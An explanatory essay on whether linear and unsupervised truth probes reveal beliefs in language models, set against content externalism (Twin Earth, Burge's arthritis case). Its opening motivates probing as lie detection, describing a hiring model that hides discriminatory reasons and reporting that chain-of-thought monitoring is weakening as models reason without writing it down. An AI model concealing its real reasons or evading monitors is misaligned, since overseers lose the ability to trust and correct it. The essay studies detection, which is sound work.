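# Content externalism and the search for beliefs inside language models

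## What a probe reads and what a belief is

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. For some years researchers have tried to find out what such a model takes to be true by looking inside it instead of asking it. They train small classifiers, called probes, on the numbers the network computes while it processes a sentence, and several groups report that true and false sentences produce different patterns in these numbers. Some of these groups speak of a "truth direction" and others of the model's beliefs. Content externalism, a leading view in the philosophy of mind, raises a problem for attributing beliefs to a model on this evidence. It holds that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings, community or history, and a probe has no access to any of these. How serious the problem is depends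 on what a probe measures and what a belief is.

The practical reason to look for a model's beliefs is mostly to catch lies. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, imagine a model that interviews job candidates and recommends whom to hire. It could give respectable reasons while basing its recommendation on the candidate's race or gender, and its text alone would not reveal this. Recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which helps overseers, but this evidence is getting weaker. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), published in December by the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". One of the tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can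 solve without writing down its working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also predicts that written reasoning will become a poorer guide as models grow, and mentions a model's actions and its internal activity as other things to monitor.

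### From a sentence to a list of numbers

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that dates from 2017. Given the sentence "Paris is in France," the software first cuts it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the list for "in" gains information from "Paris" and "is". A small network then processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token.

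An activation here is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. Llama-3-8B, a small model that often appears in probe studies, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, so a five-token sentence gives 160 activations. Information flows only forwards through the sentence, so the activations at the word "Paris" are the same whether the sentence goes on to end in "France" or "Italy". Researchers who want to read something about a whole statement therefore usually take the activation at its last token.

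The model computes new activations for each text, but its weights, the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input, stay fixed after training. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights so that the model assigns a higher probability to the token that comes next in each passage of text. In post-training, they adjust the weights further, for example to favor answers that human raters prefer.

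### How a linear probe works

A probe is a separate program from the model. Its input is an activation, not the sentence. To train a probe for truth, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes, researchers run many statements through the model, save the activation for each, and fit a classifier to predict the labels "true" and "false" from the activations. The experimenter has to supply these labels, which serve as the ground truth. Training the probe does not change the model.

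A linear probe is the simplest useful kind. It computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where h is the activation and w is a list of weights of the same length. The product w·h means: multiply each number in h by its partner in w and add up the results. The constant b shifts the total, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)) for a total z, squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1. If p is above 0.5, the probe classifies the statement as true. One can picture w as an arrow in the space of possible activations, with b fixing where along the arrow the border between "true" and "false" lies. When an arrow of this sort also sorts statements that played no part in fitting it, researchers call it a truth direction.

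There are several ways to find w. Logistic regression adjusts w and b step by step until p is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. A cruder method subtracts the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones and uses the difference as w. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark's "mass-mean" probes are based on this method, and later work such as *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) has adopted them.

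Herrmann and Levinstein explain the idea with a toy model whose activations have only two numbers. With invented figures, it might go like this:

| Statement | Label | h | w·h + b | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (4, 1) | 7 | 0.999 |
| Rome is in Italy | true | (2, 3) | 3 | 0.95 |
| Paris is in Italy | false | (1, 0) | −3 | 0.05 |
| Rome is in France | false | (−1, 2) | −7 | 0.001 |
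| Madrid is in Spain | new | (2, 1) | 1 | 0.73 |

The activations for the two true statements average (3, 2) and those for the two false ones average (0, 1), so the mean difference is w = (3, 1). The midpoint between the averages is (1.5, 1.5), where w·h equals 6, so setting b = −6 puts the border there. The new statement, about Madrid, has the activation (2, 1) and scores 3×2 + 1×1 − 6 = 1. That gives p = 0.73, so the probe classifies it as true.

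A probe finds whatever separates the two groups of statements it was given, so whether it finds truth depends on how those statements were chosen. Suppose the experimenter had used only "Paris is in France" and "Rome is in France". The mean difference would then be (5, −1), which points partly from false to true and partly from Rome to Paris. "Rome is in Italy" would still land on the correct side of the border, but only about 0.2 from it, compared with 0.95 before.

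Researchers often score a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that it gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gets 1.

Linear probes work well for many properties besides truth. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), they recovered the subject, verb and object of a sentence from the activation at its full stop. Probing resembles decoding brain scans, but the measurements are much more precise. *Understanding Large Language Models* points out that a single point in a typical scan averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. Someone studying a language model can read every number in it exactly and change any of them, so imprecise measurement would not explain a failure to find beliefs.

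### Attitude, content and vehicle

Someone who believes that Paris is in France takes a stance towards something that can be true or false. Philosophers call the stance the attitude and the thing that can be true or false the content, and they call the pair a propositional attitude. People can have different attitudes towards the same content. A pupil may believe that Paris is in France, a second pupil may doubt it, and a novelist may suppose it for a story. Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that the difference between attitudes is crucial for safety. A system that believes a war has broken out is in a very different state from a system that has the war as its goal, though the content is the same.

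The content also differs from its vehicle, the physical or computational state that carries it. In the toy model, the vehicle for "Paris is in France" is the pair (4, 1). In a reader, it is some pattern of brain activity. As a pair of numbers, (4, 1) has a length and lies near some other pairs, but it is neither true nor false. The content it carries, if any, is true and is about Paris. Separately trained models will generally have quite different numbers for the same sentence, so one content can have many vehicles.

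People still believe that Paris is in France while they are asleep. Chalmers distinguishes such standing beliefs, which in a neural network would be stored in the weights, from judgments active at a given moment, which would show up in the activations. The usual truth probe takes activations as input, so at best it detects judgments. Those activations are a vehicle, meaning an internal state that can carry content. Calling the probe's output a belief assumes both that the state has a particular content and that the model takes the attitude of belief toward it.

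### Information, representation, belief

People discussing probes tend to conflate three claims about the sentence "Paris is in France". The weakest is that the activation carries information about whether the sentence is true. A stronger claim is that the model represents the sentence as true. The strongest is that the model believes that Paris is in France.

A thing carries information about whatever it reliably correlates with. Tree rings, for example, carry information about a tree's age. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, note that on the loosest notion of representation, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. A linear probe that succeeds on new statements shows a little more than correlation, because it shows that the information is in a convenient format. The retina's output already contains the information about which object a person is looking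 at, but in a form too tangled for any weighted sum to extract. Later stages of the visual system untangle it. If a weighted sum can extract truth from an activation, the model's next layer could plausibly extract it too.

Findings elsewhere give reason to doubt that the next layer uses the information a probe decodes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work on human vision in which an object's category could be decoded from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised it. The paper cites similar findings for language models, which encode grammatical properties that their task does not require.

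Most philosophers require at least this kind of use before they call something a representation. Jacqueline Harding's criteria, restated in *Representation in large language models* (2025), are that an activation carries information about some property, that the system uses this information to perform its task, and that the activation can misrepresent. Correlation alone doesn't allow for misrepresentation. Baker and colleagues give the example of a brain region that responds to faces and, let us suppose, responds in the same way to electrical sockets that look like faces. If we treat the region as a detector of faces-or-sockets, it never errs. To say that it mistakes a socket for a face, we need a reason to think it represents faces specifically, such as the job it does for the person. *Representation in large language models* nevertheless proposes leaving error off the list of tests, on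 the grounds that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. The requirement of use is less contentious, and testing it involves changing the activation and seeing what the model then does.

Belief also requires the right attitude toward what is represented. A model that is halfway through a story in which Paris is in Italy may well represent Paris as being in Italy, and use that to choose its next words, without believing it. *Are language models rational?* (2024) sets out a more general argument that a model's internal states might represent things without ever being beliefs, because the standard they are trained to meet is fitting text, not truth. Herrmann and Levinstein think arguments of this type confuse a system's goal with its means of achieving it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth about many things because doing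 so helps them reproduce. That seems right, but it shows only that a text predictor could have beliefs.

### What externalism adds

Content externalism is the view that the content of some mental states depends partly on things outside the thinker, such as the physical environment, the language community or the past. Two thinkers could therefore be exactly alike inside but be thinking about different things.

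Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth story is the best-known argument for content externalism, but names make the idea plausible without science fiction. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a book by the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, uses the sentence "John is in Paris". Examining the speaker alone would not show which city "Paris" refers to, because that depends on how people have used the name over the centuries. Once a probe p = sigmoid(w·h + b) is fitted, the only input that varies from one reading to the next is h. If two models had the same activation, but their uses of "Paris" traced back to different cities, the probe would give the same number for both.

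The challenge of undetermined content is that a probe cannot settle which content a state has. The state may still have a definite content, but the researcher needs facts from outside the model to know what it is. Chalmers suggests that interpreters could add such facts to their input. For Paris this looks easy enough, because everyone knows which city the training text was about.

The challenge of absent content goes further by questioning whether a model's states are about the world at all. A model trained only on text has never seen a city or drunk a glass of water. Some externalists hold that a system represents water only if it has the right causal connection to water. On this view, if text does not provide that connection, the model's states have no content about the world. More facts about the model's surroundings would not settle what its states represent, because the connection needed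 for them to represent anything there would be missing. The probe would still work as a classifier, but the patterns it sorted would not be about anything outside the text.

The challenge of different content is that the state is about something other than what the researcher claims. Chalmers calls it a "tricky" question whether a language model's attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world. Perhaps the activation for "Paris is in France" represents that people would write this sentence, and has nothing to do with where Paris is. Both readings predict the same labels on a list of familiar facts and obvious falsehoods, so even a perfect AUROC would not be evidence for one over the other. To separate them, an experimenter needs true statements that hardly anyone writes, or false ones that people often repeat.

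## What truth probes have found

Researchers have mostly trained truth probes on short statements about cities, animals or sums that are plainly true or plainly false. The better probes label more than nine in ten of these statements correctly, even on topics that were missing from their training. It is harder to work out which property the probes detect. Much of the research since 2023 has identified a property that usually goes together with truth and built a dataset in which the two don't go together.

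### Probes that learn from labels

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built one of the early truth probes in 2023. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) describes the design. Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 statements on six topics, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat" (false), and ran them through OPT-6.7b, a language model from Facebook. Their probe was a small four-layer neural network, so it could pick up patterns that no weighted sum captures. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, to check that it had not just learned to recognize truths about particular topics.

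Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probe for LLaMA-30b, a larger model, and got accuracies between 69% and 97%, depending on the topic and the layer. They then negated statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", for example. Anyone who believes the original should reject the negated version, so a probe that reads beliefs should give opposite results for the two. The probes were right 81–83% of the time on the original scientific facts but only 37–41% of the time on the negated ones, which is worse than chance. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53–60%.

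An accuracy well below 50% shows that the probe systematically labels true negated statements false and false ones true, whereas 50% would show only that it does no better than chance. The probe must have learned some property that correlates with truth in ordinary sentences and with falsehood in negated ones, such as the association between the earth, orbiting and the sun.

Labels also cause problems for detecting beliefs. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A perfect belief probe would classify "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true, and the experimenter would count this as a mistake. Accuracy measures agreement with the experimenter's labels, so it is evidence about the model's beliefs only where the model and the experimenter agree. And if an overseer wants to use a model to learn something no human knows, there are no labels for it.

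### Searching without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to train a truth probe without true/false labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that exactly one of a clear statement and its negation is true, whatever the world is like.

Each yes-or-no question becomes a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x+) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x−). The researchers run both through the model and save the activations. From each "Yes" activation they subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations, and they do the same for "No", because otherwise the easiest difference to find would be the final word. Then they adjust the w and b of a linear probe until the following quantity, averaged over all the questions, is as small as possible:

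(p(x+) − (1 − p(x−)))² + min(p(x+), p(x−))²

The term before the plus sign penalizes inconsistency. If the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9, it should give "No" 0.1, so p(x+) should equal 1 − p(x−). A probe could meet this condition by assigning 0.5 to everything. The term after the plus sign prevents that by squaring the smaller of the two probabilities, which pushes one of them towards 0. A probe could minimize this second term alone by assigning 0 to everything, but the consistency term rules that out.

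| p(x+) | p(x−) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows have the same total, so the method can sort questions into two groups but doesn't identify which group has the answer "Yes". For scoring, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

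Over ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average. Asking the models directly and comparing the probabilities of the two answers got 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels got 83.7%. A smaller experiment bears more directly on lie detection. Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before each new question to try to get the model to imitate them. This worked on UnifiedQA, and the accuracy of its own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model stayed about the same, going from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the activations still carried information about the right answer even though the output had become less accurate. The misleading examples didn't affect most of the other models, so this result rests mainly on a single model.

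CCS depends on the assumption that few properties other than truth would give a low total. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this is false. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it does not. A probe with p(x+) = h and p(x−) = 1 − h has a consistency term of (h − (1 − (1 − h)))², which is always 0. Its confidence term is min(h, 1 − h)², which is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0. A probe whose output depends only on whether the number of letters is even therefore gets a perfect score.

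The proof leaves open whether a linear probe could compute such a property and whether training would find it, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. They gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews and asked whether each was positive or negative. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text, the accuracy of CCS on the reviews fell to 50%, and in many runs the probe instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews, and included a randomly chosen verdict from her. The probes then predicted Alice's verdict instead of whether the review was positive. Plots of the activations still showed some separation between positive and negative reviews, but less than between Alice's positive and negative verdicts.

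Two simpler methods, which look for the strongest pattern in the activations and use no consistency term, behaved similarly. CCS seems to find whatever yes-or-no property stands out most. On ordinary questions, that property is often whether the answer is right, which shows how prominent that information is. But the consistency requirement does little to pick out truth. The later studies described here went back to using labels and chose their statements more carefully.

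### True statements and likely statements

A probe that seems to detect truth in a language model may instead detect how likely the text is, an obvious alternative since the model was trained to predict text. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built datasets that separate the two. One has statements of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]", another says what Spanish words mean in English, and two compare numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine. The city and translation datasets also have negated versions. Each country appears about as often in the false city statements as in the true ones, so a probe can't do well by learning that sentences ending in "China" tend to be true.

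For ordinary statements about cities, the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text has a correlation of 0.85 with the statement's truth, on a scale from −1 (perfect opposition) to 1 (perfect agreement). For translations, the correlation is 0.95. When the statements are negated, it falls to −0.63 for cities and −0.89 for translations, because the model still favors the word that would complete the ordinary statement. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, it rates France as the most probable country. A probe that tracked this probability instead of truth would therefore get most negated statements wrong.

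Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to detect likelihood, using text that states no particular fact and ends with either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. These probes did well on the ordinary translations, as expected from the 0.95, but worse than chance on datasets where truth and likelihood are negatively correlated. This result, among the clearest in the literature, shows that the truth probes in these models don't rely only on the likelihood of the text.

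The best-known transfer result also comes from Marks and Tegmark. In models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, a probe trained only on comparisons of numbers classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly, although the two datasets have hardly any words in common. In the 7-billion model, the activations for number comparisons grouped by superficial features, such as whether the sentence contained "eighty". In the 13-billion model, true and false statements separated, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". The two directions lined up only in the 70-billion model. One possible reason such a direction forms during training is that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, as Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. Marks and Tegmark also showed that pushing activations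 along the direction changes the model's answers, an experiment covered with the other interventions below.

### Negation

A year later, Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler offered an explanation for the reversed verdicts on negated statements. In *Truth is Universal* (2024), they argued that true and false statements separate along two directions instead of one. One direction separates true from false whether or not the sentence contains "not". The other also separates them, but true and false statements swap sides when they are negated.

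An example with invented numbers shows how this produces accuracies below 50%. Let the first number in each activation stand for truth. Let the second stand for whether the city and the country belong together, and let it be three times as large:

| Statement | Label | h | Score, trained on ordinary sentences only | Score, trained on both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (1, 3) | 20 | 2 |
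| Paris is in Italy | false | (−1, −3) | −20 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Italy | true | (1, −3) | −16 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France | false | (−1, 3) | 16 | −2 |

With only the two ordinary sentences as training data, the difference between the averages is w = (2, 6). This probe relies mostly on the second number and gets both negated sentences wrong by a wide margin. With all four sentences as training data, the differences in the second number cancel, so w = (2, 0), and the probe classifies all four sentences correctly. Marks and Tegmark guess that the misleading property might be "close association".

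Bürger and his coauthors built a classifier that uses both directions. Their method, as *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it, fits one direction to the labels "true" and "false" over ordinary and negated statements together, and a second direction to the labels "ordinary" and "negated". A final small classifier then combines each activation's positions along the two directions. The method reached 94% accuracy on simple statements. The two-direction structure appeared in several models, including Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B.

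*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports the same reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model. A direction fitted to ordinary statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new ordinary statements and 0.079 on negated ones. A direction fitted to both kinds reached 0.954 on the negated statements.

More recent work suggests that the two directions depend partly on which layer one probes. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a separate probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 onwards, a probe trained on ordinary city statements is nearly perfect on other statements of that kind. At layers 4 to 10, though, its AUROC on negated statements is close to 0, so nearly every true one scores lower than nearly every false one. In the middle layers, a probe trained on the same data handles negation well.

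Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation in the activations each direction accounts for. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation accounts for about 38% and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which *Truth is Universal* had analyzed, each accounts for about 33%, and in later layers the general direction accounts for more. A plausible reading is that the model computes early whether Paris and France belong together and incorporates the "not" some layers later.

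This does not explain everything, because Levinstein and Herrmann's probes still failed on negation when they used activations from the last few layers of a 60-layer model. Several things could be responsible, since their probe was a neural network rather than a weighted sum and their statements were messier. Vicidomini's reversal also occurs halfway through the network, at layer 14 of 28. The most reliable remedy so far is to include many negated statements in the training data.

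### How far one direction reaches

If a model had a single internal signal for truth, a probe that found it on one kind of statement should work on every kind that the model can judge. Poulis and colleagues tested this by making the statements gradually harder. Their statements about cities start with single facts, move on to negations and conjunctions, and end with counting, such as the claim that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. Their sums have one operation, as in "37 + 15 = 52", or two or three.

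True and false statements separate in the early layers for simple facts, but much later and less well for sums and for counting over five or six cities. A probe trained on the five-city task reaches an AUROC of 0.82 on new examples of that task, while one trained on counting over two cities reaches only 0.57 on the five-city task. Sums with two or three operations show a similar decline. But a probe trained on one-step sums averages an AUROC of 0.96 at layer 25 on the simple city facts, their negations and their conjunctions.

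The probes may score low on hard tasks because a model with 8 billion parameters has not finished counting by the full stop, so the activation there does not yet encode a definite count. Poulis and colleagues did not compare their probes with the models' own answers, which leaves this explanation untested. The drop from 0.82 to 0.57 is harder to explain this way, because the activation does contain the information, and a probe trained on an easier version of the same task uses the wrong direction to read it. But the harder statements are also longer, and the probe may be sensitive to length.

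The prompt also affects which direction separates true statements from false ones. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before statements about cities, this direction was almost at right angles to the one found without the question. A probe trained on bare statements can therefore fail on the same statements in a different setting. The question also improved some transfers, raising the one-step-sum probe's average on the simple facts to 1.0. Perhaps a model does more to evaluate a statement when the prompt asks whether it is correct than when the statement appears alone.

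Vicidomini studied fourteen models of about three billion parameters or fewer, using pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". For each pair, Vicidomini subtracted one sentence's activation from the other's, and then found the single direction along which these differences were largest. This step doesn't require knowing which sentence is true, because swapping the two only reverses the sign of the difference. The method needs a label only once, to decide which end of the direction means "true".

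A small design choice can skew a probe's results. Vicidomini reads the activation at the full stop, which is the same token in both sentences, so the two activations are identical before the first layer and the AUROC there is exactly 0.5. Without the full stop, the last token is "star" in one sentence and "planet" in the other. The average AUROC before the first layer is then 0.534, so the method picks up a little from the words themselves.

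On 250 pairs from CounterFact, a collection of facts that includes many obscure ones, the single direction reached an AUROC between 0.616 and 0.876, depending on the model. A full linear probe reached between 0.644 and 0.903. These scores are far below those for cities, probably because the models haven't learned many of the facts. When prompted to complete 200 of the CounterFact statements, the models got between 26% and 42% right. On 45 pairs of well-known facts, which Qwen2.5-1.5B can reproduce, the single direction scored 0.938 and the full probe 0.989.

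Within the Qwen, Llama and Granite families, the models that complete more facts also have higher single-direction scores. Of the two Gemma models, however, the one that completes slightly fewer facts scores much higher, 0.876 against 0.777. Vicidomini also claims that within a family, the gap between the single direction and the full probe shrinks as models complete more facts. The figures support this less well. From the smallest Qwen model to the next, the share of facts completed rises from 28% to 32%, but the gap widens slightly, from 0.057 to 0.062.

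The link with knowledge is encouraging for anyone who hopes to find beliefs. A probe can extract from an activation only what the model has learned, and where the model has learned little, its activations for true and false statements are hard to tell apart. However, both 2026 studies used small models. The largest that either Poulis and colleagues or Vicidomini probed has 9 billion parameters, and Marks and Tegmark had found that transfer improved with size up to 70 billion. The limits found in small models may not apply to the much larger ones now in use.

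### What the wording gives away

A probe score can also be high because a statement's wording predicts whether it is true. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes that researchers compare each score with a floor, the score a simple classifier gets from the text alone. For truth probes, the classifier uses no language model or knowledge of the world, only the words, word pairs and short strings of letters in each statement. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's success isn't evidence that the model adds any information beyond the wording.

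Within most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets the floor is close to 50%, so a statement's wording barely helps predict whether it is true. The number comparisons are the exception, with floors of 97% and 99%. A sentence that begins "Ninety-eight is larger than" is nearly always true, and a classifier can learn this from examples without representing numbers as quantities. Training and testing a probe on these comparisons therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the model represents truth.

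Wording explains much less of the probes' success at transfer. Garg trained the wording classifier on the number comparisons and tested it on the Spanish translations, where it was right 49% of the time. The published probes were right 97% of the time. They closed (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 94%, of the gap between the classifier's score and a perfect score. In the transfer from ordinary and negated city statements to negated translations, the classifier was right 50% of the time and the probes 96% and 99%. But in the same paper, wording alone does about as well as published probes that predict a user's age, gender, education or social status from a conversation.

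Two other transfers went badly for the truth probes:

| Training data | Test data | Wording alone | Probe, 13-billion model | Probe, 70-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of number comparison | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| City statements, ordinary and negated | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| City statements, ordinary only | Negated city statements | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
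| "Larger than" only | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the bottom row, the classifier learns to label a statement "true" when it starts with a big number, a rule that is always wrong for the new statements. The probe on the 13-billion-parameter model makes nearly the same mistake. In the row above, the larger model does worse than the smaller one and falls below 50%, so using a larger model evidently does not make up for a one-sided training set.

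### Properties that coincide with truth

These studies support a claim about information. In models of moderate size, the activation at the end of a simple statement carries information, in a form that a weighted sum can extract, that separates true statements from false ones across quite different topics. Several properties that might have accounted for this cannot be the whole explanation. Others remain as good a description of the probes' success as truth is:

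| Property | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Containing certain words | Wording classifiers fail on transfers where probes succeed | Excluded for those transfers, but sufficient within the number comparisons |
| Being likely text | Likelihood probes do worse than chance where likelihood and truth diverge | Excluded in the LLaMA-2 models |
| Naming things that belong together | Negated statements | Excluded for probes that learned from both kinds of sentence, but a good explanation of many other probes |
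| Being something the model recalls | Transfer from one-step sums to city facts | Doubtful |
| Being widely believed, or believed by educated people | None | Open |
| Being uncontroversial | None | Open |
| Being easy to verify | None | Open |

Recall is a serious candidate for what truth probes detect. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) claims that internal states mainly reflect the recall of knowledge, not truthfulness. A model that has absorbed a popular error may recall it as easily as a fact. The transfer from sums counts against recall as a general explanation, because a model presumably has to work out many of the sums instead of remembering them. But the evidence comes from small models, which may have memorized some of the easier sums.

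Marks and Tegmark say that they do not try to separate truth from being uncontroversial, widely believed, or believed by educated people. They deliberately chose simple, undisputed statements so that the models would be likely to know the answers. One of their more varied test sets has the same limitation for a different reason. Human raters labelled its statements, and Marks and Tegmark kept only those on which the raters agreed, so "true" in that dataset more or less means "believed by everyone who was asked".

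Arithmetic statements narrow down a little what a probe might be detecting. Hardly anyone has considered whether (37 + 15) − 4 is 48, so it would be odd to call this widely believed. But anyone who checked would accept it, so the probe could still be detecting what people would accept or what is easy to verify.

To tell whether a probe detects truth or common belief, one would train it on everyday facts and then test it, without further training, on claims that most people get wrong. TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, is suitable for this test. Vicidomini used it and found an AUROC of only 0.656 for the single direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B, against 0.795 on CounterFact. But Vicidomini fitted the direction to pairs from TruthfulQA itself, so the low score does not show whether a probe trained on everyday facts would classify popular mistakes as true or false.

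## Putnam, Burge and the argument from internal duplicates

Even a probe that distinguished truth from common belief would have only an activation as its input. Externalists think an activation alone can't determine what a belief is about, mainly because of two thought experiments from the 1970s. Each compares a thinker with an internally identical duplicate in different surroundings.

### Twin Earth

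Hilary Putnam gave the fullest version of his story in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), after a shorter one in *Meaning and Reference* (1973). He was attacking two assumptions that he found in most earlier theories of meaning. The first is that knowing what a word means is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state. The second is that a word's meaning determines its extension, the set of things the word is true of. These states are "narrow", meaning that being in one requires nothing to exist besides the thinker. Ordinary jealousy isn't narrow, because a man who is jealous of his neighbor must have a neighbor. If both assumptions were correct, two people in the same narrow state would have to use a word for the same things.

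Twin Earth is a planet just like ours, where people even speak English, except that the liquid in its lakes and taps has a long chemical formula, which Putnam shortens to XYZ. It looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, and people there call it "water". Putnam sets the story in about 1750, before chemists on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Oscar lives on Earth and has a counterpart on Twin Earth who looks like him, has the same feelings and thinks in the same words. (A real duplicate of Oscar would need H2O in his cells, but this problem is specific to the example of water.) Putnam concludes that Oscar's word "water" applies to H2O and his counterpart's to XYZ, so their narrow states do not determine what their words apply to.

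Putnam holds that someone who points at a lake and says "this is water" means that liquid and whatever is the same liquid as it. Which samples are the same liquid is a question of fact, and the answer may take centuries to find. So an Englishman who called a glass of XYZ "water" in 1750 would have been making a mistake that nobody at the time could correct. This is Putnam's reply to the objection that in 1750 the word applied to anything clear and drinkable, and that chemists narrowed it later.

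Putnam's other well-known example uses ordinary trees. He admits that he can't tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two are exactly the same. His word "elm" still applies only to elms, because other English speakers can tell the trees apart and he relies on them. He calls this the division of linguistic labor. If the two words were swapped on Twin Earth, his duplicate there would mean beeches by "elm".

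One real case, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013), is that the names of two salad greens, "chicory" and "endive", are swapped between American and British English. An American and a Briton who know little about salad could have exactly the same ideas about "chicory" and still be talking about different plants.

### The arthritis case

Putnam's conclusion was about words, and he allowed that the two Oscars might have the same beliefs about what each calls "water". Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge soon extended the point to beliefs, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* recounts. If Oscar's thought is about H2O and his counterpart's is about XYZ, the two men do not believe the same thing.

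In *Individualism and the mental*, Burge (1979) used an example in which only other people's use of a word varies. A patient has many true beliefs about his arthritis, including that he has had it for years and that it hurts more in his wrists than his ankles. He also fears it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, accepts the correction and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

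Burge then imagines that the patient has lived a physically identical life up to that visit. He has had the same diseases and sensations and has heard and spoken the same words. He picked up "arthritis" from casual conversation or reading, and never came across anything for or against applying it to a thigh. But in this version doctors and dictionaries also apply the word to various ailments outside the joints. Philosophers sometimes call this wider condition "tharthritis".

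In the last step, Burge argues that the patient has no beliefs about arthritis in the imagined community, since no word he knows there means arthritis and it is hard to see how he could have picked up the notion. When he says "I have arthritis in my thigh" there, he expresses a different belief. The sentence is false in the actual community but may well be true in the imagined one.

| | Twin Earth | The arthritis case |
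|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | Appearance, feelings, inner speech | Physical history, sensations, words heard and spoken |
| Varied | The liquid that people call "water" | How other people use "arthritis" |
| Conclusion | The duplicates' words apply to different things | The patient has different beliefs |

Burge's example applies more widely than Putnam's, because it works for any word that someone uses competently without fully understanding it.

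### What externalism leaves in the head

Philosophers state this shared conclusion in terms of supervenience. One set of facts supervenes on another if the first cannot differ without some difference in the second. A painting's symmetry supervenes on how its paint is arranged, but whether it is a portrait of Anna or of her identical twin does not, because two paintings could match brushstroke for brushstroke even if a different sister sat for each. According to *Must Psychology Be Individualistic*, Burge holds that the contents of beliefs and desires do not supervene on the individual who has them.

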